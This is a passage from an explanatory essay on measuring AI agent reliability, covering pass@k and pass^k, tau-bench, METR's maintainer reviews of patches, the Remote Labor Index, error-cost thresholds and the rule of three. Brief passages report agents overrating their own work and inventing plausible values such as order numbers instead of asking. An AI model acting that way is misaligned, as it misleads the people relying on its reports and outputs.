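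*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) made a different objection, that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. After longer training on more varied tasks, the model solved some problems it had failed at every attempt before the training. This is good evidence of a large improvement but weaker evidence of a new ability, because sampling cannot prove that the earlier success rate was zero. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

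The two sides may both be right about different training runs. Which one is right about a given run hardly matters to the wholesaler, because a rise from 5% to 90% makes an unusable agent useful whatever the cause. It matters more to a forecaster. If training mainly makes existing abilities dependable, an untrained model's pass@k is an early indication of what the next trained model will do on its first try, but it will miss some of the abilities that training adds.

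### Repeated trials in simulated customer service

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a company's written policy while changing bookings or orders in a database. The verifier compares the final database with the correct one. In 2024 GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks overall. In the retail part, its pass^8 was below 25%, meaning it handled fewer than a quarter of the requests correctly in all eight trials. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, also gives the simulated customer things to do, such as changing settings on a phone, so an agent can now fail by giving poor instructions.

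Current models do much better. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, covers 15 agents and includes results on the airline part of τ-bench. The study uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. The tracker's tables give each agent's average success and outcome consistency, but not pass^k. Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail.

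These two numbers are enough to work out pass^2 and pass@2. When two runs of a task disagree, exactly one of them succeeded. So pass^2 is the average success rate minus half the chance of disagreement, and pass@2 is the average plus the same amount. With n runs per task, half the chance of disagreement equals (1 − outcome consistency) × n / (4(n − 1)). The table applies these formulas to the figures on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models.

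| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^2 (approx.) | pass@2 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 50% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 60% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 76% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 75% | 89% |

The last two columns are approximate because the number of runs is uncertain. The study's protocol calls for five runs per task, but 82.1% is 64 out of 78, which fits three runs of 26 tasks and can't come from five runs. Each estimate is halfway between the values for three and five runs, which differ by at most about two points.

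Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average, but it does no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash when two runs must both succeed. On these figures, an airline would have little reason to prefer it for changing bookings unattended. It might be the better choice if the airline had a reliable check and time for a second try, though a difference of three points is less than one task out of 26.

### Four dimensions of reliability

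Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure more than whether an agent succeeds every time. They looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four properties that kept recurring. The study turns these into twelve metrics, each with a best score of 1:

- Consistency covers outcomes, the path an agent takes and the resources it uses. Two path metrics compare which kinds of action the agent takes on each run and in what order. A resource metric compares costs, running times and the like.
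- Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a cap of 1. The changes are technical faults, new data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence in its own work matches the results. The main metric is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 on that task, compared with 0.01 if it is right.
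- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm could follow. A violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity, and the score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times their average severity.

Overall reliability is the unweighted average of the first three. Safety stays separate because an average can hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does serious damage in the remaining 1%.

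The final version covers 15 models, up from 14 in the first draft. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released them between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides τ-bench, the researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests whether a general assistant can search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Each GAIA question has a single answer, as Princeton's *Benchmark* page explains, and the agent must match it exactly.

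On top of the five planned runs per task, the researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or making a change the customer hadn't approved.

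On the tracker, average success ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Agents take similar kinds of action from run to run (0.77 to 0.90) but are less consistent in their order (0.58 to 0.78). The order matters little for a web search, but when a payment must follow an approval, this variation makes an agent's work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can do a task in more ways.

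Predictability needs separate scores for calibration and discrimination. An agent that gets 80% of invoices right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which invoices to check. Discrimination, as the study calls it, measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a higher calibration score (0.79 versus 0.63). However, its discrimination score was lower (0.57 versus 0.77), so its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

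### Does a task that always fails count as consistent?

If every run of a task fails, p is 0 and the task's outcome consistency is (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, the same as for a task that always succeeds. An agent that did nothing would therefore have perfect outcome consistency. The weakest agent in the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 for GPT-5.5, which succeeds on about 71%.

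Rabanser and colleagues chose this because they wanted a measure that didn't simply repeat the success rate. Outcome consistency shows that Agent B, which scores 1, is easier to manage than Agent A, which scores 0.04. But a buyer can't tell from the score whether the work gets done, so it is only useful next to the success rate.

The first draft used a different formula, which also gave 1 to a task that always failed. It divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but used a version of the variance meant for estimating a wider population from a small sample. With five runs, that version is 25% too large, so every task with mixed results scored below zero and the software raised the score to zero. A task with four successes in five runs scored the same as an even split, while the corrected formula gives it 0.36. The range of 30% to 75% for outcome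 consistency in Rabanser and colleagues' essay comes from the old formula. The corrected scores on the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87, though they also include newer models and repaired software.

The old score is still useful despite the mistake, because it is the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives an old score of 0.538 on the 26 airline tasks, which is 14 tasks, and an average success of 67.7%, or 88 of 130 runs. The other 12 tasks had mixed results, with at most four successes each, or 48 in total. The remaining 40 or more successes must come from at least eight tasks that GPT-5.2 completed in all five runs. Its pass^5 was therefore between 31% (eight tasks) and 54% (all 14). It completed at least 20 tasks at least once, so its pass@5 was at least 77%.

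Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page reports that all runs agreed on 11 tasks, a share of 0.423, and that average success was 42.3%. By the same arithmetic, this older model's pass^5 was at most 31%, which is the lowest figure possible for GPT-5.2.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, especially on GAIA. According to Princeton, newer models fit this pattern, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. But how much reliability has improved depends heavily on how one measures it.

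Google's models have improved faster on the stricter everyday standard of success every time than on average success. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, average success on the airline tasks rose by about 22 points, while pass^2, the rate of success on both of two attempts, rose by about 26. Between 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the gains were about 10 and 15 points. Some of the faster rise in pass^2 is unavoidable, since it has to catch up as the average approaches 100%, but a business that needs the same job done right twice would still see an improvement.

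Outcome consistency can stay the same despite such progress. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 80%, its outcome consistency stays at 0.36, while its pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 33%. Agents that used to fail every time can even become less consistent as they begin to succeed.

Another weakness of the overall score is that the main measure of predictability depends on accuracy, although the study's metrics are supposed to be independent of it. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, it scores 1 on each success and 0 on each failure, so its predictability equals its success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes close to this on the airline tasks, with 59.0% success and a predictability of 0.60. Gemini 3.5 Flash has 80.8% and 0.82. Both have discrimination scores just above chance, so the gain in predictability probably comes from more successes rather than better confidence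 estimates. Some models' predictability differs more from their success rate. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows a predictability of 0.80 on a benchmark where it succeeded only 62.8% of the time.

Robustness is already at least 0.84 for all 15 agents and can't exceed 1. One third of the overall score therefore has little room to rise, and another third can stay flat while an agent improves. Even if predictability rose as fast as accuracy, it would raise the overall score only a third as fast. Some of the lag therefore comes from how the overall score is averaged. The separate scores are better evidence, and they support the narrower claim that discrimination has improved little on GAIA and that agents still vary from run to run.

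A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, strongly recommended the paper for acceptance but objected that equal weights can't suit every use. A bank, for example, would care more about harmful errors than about steady running costs. The reviewer also asked whether some metrics rise and fall together, in which case the average counts the same property twice, and pointed out that the safety scores depend on an AI judge whose accuracy is unclear. The study reports its metrics separately, so a bank can choose its own weights, but changing the weights can't remove the judge's errors.

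The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Both are general-purpose, and neither covers medicine, law or a real accounts department. With only 26 verified airline tasks, a single task can change the average by almost four points. Faulty answer keys can also make a good agent look unreliable, because a confident right answer is marked wrong and counts as overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rises from 52.8% on all 50 airline tasks to 71.8% on the 26 verified ones, and its predictability rises from 0.56 to 0.78.

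In the earlier GAIA tests, agents could find the correct answers in a file next to the task or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made them fail every task with an Excel file, and failing a task every time counts as perfect outcome consistency. The researchers have since fixed these faults and report that the overall trend remained.

The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. The PREreview reviewer notes that businesses usually improve reliability through the scaffold, by adding retries, fallbacks and points where a person must approve the next step. The study's scores are for agents with a fixed set of these. A wholesaler that uses the same model but adds a check on bank account numbers and one retry may have a considerably more reliable agent.

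## Why do systems that pass tests fail in use?

Repeated trials show whether an agent passes a test every time, but not whether the test covers what its users need. An agent with excellent scores can still disappoint them because the test checks only part of the work, real requests leave out more detail than test prompts do, real working conditions are messier than test conditions, or nobody can use the output.

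### Tests that check only part of the work

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose a change, called a patch. The maintainers, who run the project, decide whether to merge the patch into the official version. Benchmarks usually replace their judgment with automatic tests, which run the new code and check whether its results are correct. These tests are fast and cheap, but they don't measure whether the next programmer will understand the code.

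In *Research Update* (2025), staff at METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, judged the same code by running tests and by reading it. They gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, one per task, and found none ready to merge.

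Four of those 15 passed every test. None of the four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its basic functionality that the tests missed. In one case, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. Its version did the same as the human one but was wordier and had no proper tests or documentation.

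Some of these faults are quick to repair. METR estimated that a submission that had passed the tests would need 26 minutes of human work, and that the average for all 15 was 42 minutes. Writing the change from scratch takes about 78 minutes, so even an agent whose work is never ready might save half an hour per task. But these are rough guesses by METR staff rather than by the maintainers, and someone also has to find the faults. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools.

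METR (2026) repeated the comparison with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches.

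The models passed the automatic tests on about 58% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have merged their work on only about 23%. These averages follow from two differences that METR reports, 34.9 points before an adjustment for the human patches and 24.2 points after it. The adjustment divides the models' acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches, which gives about 33%, still 24 points below the models' test score.

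With only 47 human patches, the true human acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains across that range. The comparison is also less fair to the agents because they had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while the human patches were finished versions, which usually include revisions made after review. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in its earlier study.

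The maintainers rated how close each patch was to acceptable, but METR didn't report how long the rejected ones would take to repair. The maintainers put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there, so some of the rejected human patches must have had only small problems. Small problems don't explain most of the models' rejections, because even when METR counted every patch above the 80% mark as a success, the models scored only about half as well as on the automatic tests.

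The choice of judge also changes a model's measured time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 50% success was about 50 minutes when automatic tests judged its work and about eight minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR checked 27 tasks for this problem and found only one where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept, but it hadn't chosen the tasks at random.

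### Requests that leave things unsaid

A benchmark task usually comes with an exact definition of success. But a client who orders an advertisement may give only a page of instructions, and a good freelancer fills in the rest from experience or by asking the client.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

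The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore had three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's work. A project counted as automated if most of the evaluators thought that a reasonable client would accept the AI result and that it met the brief at least as well as the professional's work did. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the AI results fail.

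At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six of 240. Those six were mostly cheap, together worth about 1.2% of what the professionals had charged for all 240. About 46% of all the AI results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or empty files, and 15% were inconsistent, for example showing a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Some results had more than one fault.

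Unclear requests can explain only part of this. The professionals who had done the work supplied the briefs, and the researchers left out projects that required talking to the client, so these briefs were probably clearer than most. An agent that delivers eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes has failed to follow a clear instruction. When the work is of poor quality, it is harder to tell whether an unclear brief is to blame. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone. The best recent model produced a much better design than earlier models had, but the prongs that hold the stone were poorly done. A jeweller would notice this, but a client might not think to mention prongs in the brief.

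Agents also handle incomplete requests badly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes an experiment in which requests lacked details the agent needed. The models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking. If an invoice has no order number, the wholesaler would much rather be asked for it than have the agent invent one.

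Newer models have narrowed the gap quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects (38 out of 240) less than a year after the launch. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The gain doesn't come from the models alone, because the test conditions had improved too. Each agent now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work.

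These figures still depend on human judges. The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. The automatic judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. GPT-5.5 had illustrated one architecture project with an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

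Newer models still fall short in the only office where a trial of them has been reported. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from her own organisation (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

People's work also gets rejected, but the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure how often, because it includes only projects that a professional had completed successfully. A typical freelancer would presumably score below 100%. Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like these are too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

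### Surroundings that differ from the test

The wholesaler's agent has to handle poor scans and photographs. It also has to search the office's files and databases, where names are inconsistent, records are missing and most of the data is irrelevant to the invoice.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examines 900 traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. Three models each attempted ten kinds of office task 30 times, with new file names and data on each attempt. One task was to create two files in a folder that didn't exist, which the instructions didn't mention. An agent could check for the folder first, or it could try to create the files, get an error message and then create the folder. In other tasks, the relevant data was among tables unrelated to the question.

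Roig found four recurring types of failure:

- Agents acted before they looked. They guessed how a database was organised, for instance, when they could have inspected it.
- They replaced something missing with something similar. In the wholesaler's office, an agent that can't find "Smyth Ltd" among the suppliers might pay "Smith Ltd".
- Irrelevant data distracted them and led them to wrong conclusions.
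- They broke down under a heavy load. They sent badly formed commands to their tools, repeated themselves endlessly, or recovered from some errors but not from others.

An ordinary test of reading or arithmetic would miss most of these failures because it gives the model only the right data. But Roig's tasks were also simulated, using a benchmark from his employer, Kamiwaza AI. The traces show how agents fail in messy environments, but not how often they would fail in a real office.

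The three models are also behind today's best, and none of them used a reasoning mode. Even so, the strongest, DeepSeek V3.1, got 92.2% right on the full benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the weakest. DeepSeek V3.1 also did better than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture. Roig attributes the gain mainly to additional reinforcement learning, which suggests that training can remove many such failures.

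Results from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, support the same conclusion. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the best success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly 18 months, with the higher score coming from an agent that used a specialised scaffold. Even people succeed on only about 78% of these tasks.

Some of the remaining failures are easy to prevent in the scaffold. The wholesaler's software could make the agent read the list of database columns before it searches, and block any payment to a supplier whose name doesn't exactly match the one on the order. Distraction is harder to prevent this way, because someone would have to specify in advance which data matters.

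### Output that people can't use

When an AI system gives advice, the result also depends on the person who follows it. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

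The trial measured what beginners achieved with the models' answers, whereas a written biology test would have scored only the answers. The beginners' results also depended on whether they asked the right questions, recognised poor answers and worked accurately with their hands. The completion rates alone don't show which of these held them back.

The trial is weak evidence that language models made no difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Most people without a language model also failed, which suggests that the work was too hard for almost any novice. Newer models may also be more helpful.

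Experts can also find an agent's output unusable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out much the same. The agents would have scored well on a test that asked only whether they could build and run the experiments, but the authors wanted research they could accept.

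Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Leading AI conferences also reject most submissions. The agents' work may still have been useful, because a researcher who takes over working code can spend the time on the question and the analysis instead. The time saved depends on how much of the code the researcher can keep.

### Was the ability missing, or was the request unclear?

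When a reviewer rejects an agent's work, the agent may be unable to do better, or nobody may have told it the reviewer's standards. A tester can find out which by giving the agent those standards and testing it again.

Suppose the maintainers of a software project accept 30 of an agent's 100 patches. The tester then adds to the request a description of what the maintainers look for and a few patches they accepted in the past, and runs the agent on 100 new tasks of similar difficulty. If the maintainers now accept 60, close to the 68% acceptance rate for human patches in METR's study, the original request was probably the main problem. If they accept 32, the agent either lacks the ability or needs some other kind of help.

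The tasks should be new because the maintainers' comments on the old ones may give away the answers. The same maintainers should judge both rounds, without knowing which patches came with the extra instructions. The agent should also have the same time and number of attempts in both rounds, since an extra attempt can succeed by luck. It also helps to give the original request to a competent outsider. If the maintainers also reject that person's work, the problem is probably in the request.

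METR's 2025 study offers some evidence of both problems. METR didn't ask the agent for documentation, which may partly explain why the documentation was missing. METR did tell the agent to run the project's formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 submissions still had formatting or similar problems. More such instructions probably wouldn't have fixed those problems, though a scaffold that ran the checks automatically might have.

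If the written standards don't help enough, the tester can have a reviewer point out faults in the work and let the agent revise it. An agent that succeeds only after this step can fix faults but doesn't notice them on its own, so the business has to keep paying for a reviewer. The reviewer might be another AI agent. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, and that results improved when a separate critic agent compared the work with the brief and sent it back for changes. It gave no separate figure for the improvement.

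Some standards are hard to write down. Mazeika and colleagues found that their checklists failed to capture professional quality. For a logo or a floor plan, the tester may do better to show the agent several accepted and rejected examples, each with the client's reasons.

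## How reliable must a system be, and how can that be shown?

Once everyone agrees on what counts as a right output, a business still has to decide how often its agent must produce one. That rate depends on what a right output is worth, what an undetected error costs and what checking costs.

### What errors and checks cost

Suppose a correctly processed invoice saves the wholesaler €5 of a clerk's time (V), an undetected error costs €500 (L), and a check that catches every error costs €2 (c). When the check catches an error, the clerk does the invoice by hand, so the wholesaler gains nothing from the agent but loses only the €2. If the agent gets a share p of invoices right, the average gain per invoice is:

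- pV − (1 − p)L without the check
- pV − c with the check

Without the check, the agent is worth using when p is above L/(V + L), which is 500/505, or 99.0%. With the check, it is worth using when p is above c/V, which is 40%. The wholesaler should drop the check when p is above 99.6%, because (1 − p)L is then below c, so the errors cost less than checking for them.

| Success rate | Gain per invoice without the check | Gain per invoice with the check |
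|---|---|---|
| 60% | −€197.00 | €1.00 |
| 90% | −€45.50 | €2.50 |
| 99% | −€0.05 | €2.95 |
| 99.6% | €2.98 | €2.98 |
| 99.9% | €4.50 | €3.00 |

An agent that gets 60% of invoices right is therefore useful if a clerk checks its work, but ruinous otherwise. In another job, the same accuracy could be profitable without checks. If the agent writes product descriptions, each correct one is worth €5, and each mistake costs only €2 because someone corrects it when a customer asks, it gains an average of €2.20 per description.

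The wholesaler can also set different thresholds for different invoices. If an error on a small invoice costs at most €20, checking it stops saving money once the system is 90% reliable.

V should measure the gain over the next-best option, which may be another AI product. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind that requires an agent to be more reliable than a chat assistant by a margin that depends on a cautious cost estimate. The formulas also use only averages. A single €500,000 payment to a fraudster could bankrupt the wholesaler, so the company may want a stricter threshold for large payments than the average cost suggests.

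### When the check misses errors

Real checks miss some errors. If a check misses a share m of them, the average gain falls to pV − (1 − p)mL − c, and the agent is worth using only when p exceeds (c + mL)/(V + mL). The required success rate rises from 40% with a perfect check to 80% with one that misses 2% of errors and 94.5% with one that misses 10%.

The 60% agent, which gained €1 per invoice with a perfect check, loses €3 per invoice if the check misses 2% of errors. To break even, it needs a check that catches 99.5% of them. An agent that is right 99% of the time can manage with a check that catches only half. That lower requirement helps because a clerk who sees one mistake in 100 invoices may well pay less attention than one who sees 40.

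Automatic checks cost almost nothing, so testing the check digits in a bank account number is worthwhile even if it catches only a few errors.

### Does each further "nine" take the same work?

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software development from 2017 to 2022, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that progress is a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. After a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, Karpathy thought that driverless cars were very close.

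If he is right, each step takes as much work as the one before but saves a tenth as much money. At 1,000 invoices a month and €500 per undetected error, going from 90% to 99% saves the wholesaler €45,000 a month. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves another €4,500, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves another €450.

Karpathy's evidence is his own experience. He recalled that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, which works out to 20 to 30 months per nine, but he gave no measurements. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, adopts his claim as a premise without testing it.

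Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reached a similar conclusion from a model. He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to do it. He also assumed that this risk halves every seven months, in line with METR's trend at the time. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting the risk to a tenth, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or about two years. If the risk halved every four months, a nine would take about 13 months.

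Ord's result is about calendar time, and developers may have used far more money and computing power in the later years. The result also extends the trend well beyond the data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons at 50% and 80% success doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days respectively, but it had too little data to measure horizons at 95% confidently. Pranay Mahendrakar, in a preprint cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), claims that every forecast of high reliability depends on which model of failure is right.

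If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent tries and a perfect check decides when to retry, each extra try allowed adds a nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Each nine therefore takes the same effort, until only systematic failures remain.

Research on training, by contrast, suggests that each additional nine of reliability could require far more computing power than the last. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses OpenAI's 2020 finding that a model's test loss, a measure of its inaccuracy, falls only slowly as developers add computing power. The relationship is a power law, so reducing the loss by a given percentage always requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. If an agent's failure rate fell with the square root of computing power, each additional nine would require 100 times as much computing power. The actual exponents for test loss are smaller, which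 would make the factor much larger. But test loss is not the same as failure on a task, and developers have other ways to improve an agent.

*Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026), a paper on estimating the work in AI projects, claims that every percentage point closer to perfection takes significantly more data, computing power and trial and error. This is compatible with Karpathy's claim, although the two seem to conflict. Going from 90% to 99% gains nine points and going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9, so if both steps take the same work, each point in the later step takes ten times as much work.

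Measured cases suggest that the work needed to gain a nine varies a great deal. The three worked examples that Gómez and Sánchez added to a prompt may have gained almost a whole nine in invoice reading for very little work. Road safety in the United States has improved much more slowly, with deaths falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, or about a fifth of a nine in 19 years. Neither case records the effort behind each successive nine, so neither can properly test Karpathy's claim. His claim is a reasonable rule of thumb for a product whose easy faults are already gone, but a weak basis for predicting when the product will reach a given reliability.

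### How many clean trials does it take?

A business also needs evidence that its agent has reached the required rate. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is q and its failures are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, testers usually look for the q that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05
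- n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- q ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.1%, so the tester can claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. An agent that failed more than 0.1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

The wholesaler's agent must process about 750 invoices without a mistake to show that it is above the 99.6% threshold for dropping the check, and 3,000, or three months' intake, to show 99.9%. If it makes one mistake, showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 invoices, and if it makes two, about 6,300. For a much looser target, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) gives 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

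An agent that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. With a true failure rate of one in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake, while an agent with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The wholesaler therefore needs either an agent much better than its target or a much longer test that allows for some mistakes.

A small number of trials is often too few to show whether a system is reliable enough. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. In its worked example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower limit on its success rate is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive.

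The wholesaler can collect most of its evidence at little extra cost by keeping the check in place from the start, because the clerk's corrections show how often the agent fails. Someone should recheck a random sample, since errors that the clerk misses will be counted as successes. The wholesaler should also decide in advance how many invoices to count. If it looks at the results every day and stops as soon as they look good, it needs a stricter formula to judge them. If the AI supplier replaces the model halfway through, the results from before the change are for a different agent.

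### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning to ask how far driverless cars must drive to prove that they are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
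|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, as three divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, because the test has to run until about 96 people have died. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers would take the fleet about 500 years.

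Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release isn't enough to prove that a developer's cars cause fewer deaths. They recommended adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot programmes, along with rules that regulators can adapt as evidence comes in. Even so, they expected some uncertainty to remain.

Crashes are common enough to measure much sooner than deaths, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurance institute IIHS, has since compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. But a lower crash rate doesn't by itself prove a lower death rate, because the remaining crashes could be more severe.

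Sometimes a mathematical proof can replace most of the trials. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion clean runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proposes proving the program correct for most inputs and testing only the rest. If those remaining inputs occur in one run in a million, the program can fail on one in 1,000 of them and still meet the target, so 3,000 clean trials on them are enough.

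The wholesaler can't easily prove that a model reads smudged digits correctly. It has a better chance with the ordinary code around the model, such as a rule that blocks payments to any account not on an approved list.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A perfect score on a benchmark of 200 tasks leaves an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate, so it can't show even 99% reliability. For a perfect score on the 26 verified airline tasks in τ-bench, the limit is about 11%. Running each task five times gives 130 results, but the extra runs don't test any kind of request that the benchmark leaves out.

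Wrong answer keys also limit how precisely a test can measure reliability. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores 98%, and an agent that scores 100% has probably memorised the answers. Testers then can't distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9% unless they find the faulty keys. If they examine only the tasks an agent failed, they will remove the errors that lowered its score but keep those that raised it. The share of wrong keys can be far higher than 2%, as it was in τ-bench's original airline tasks.

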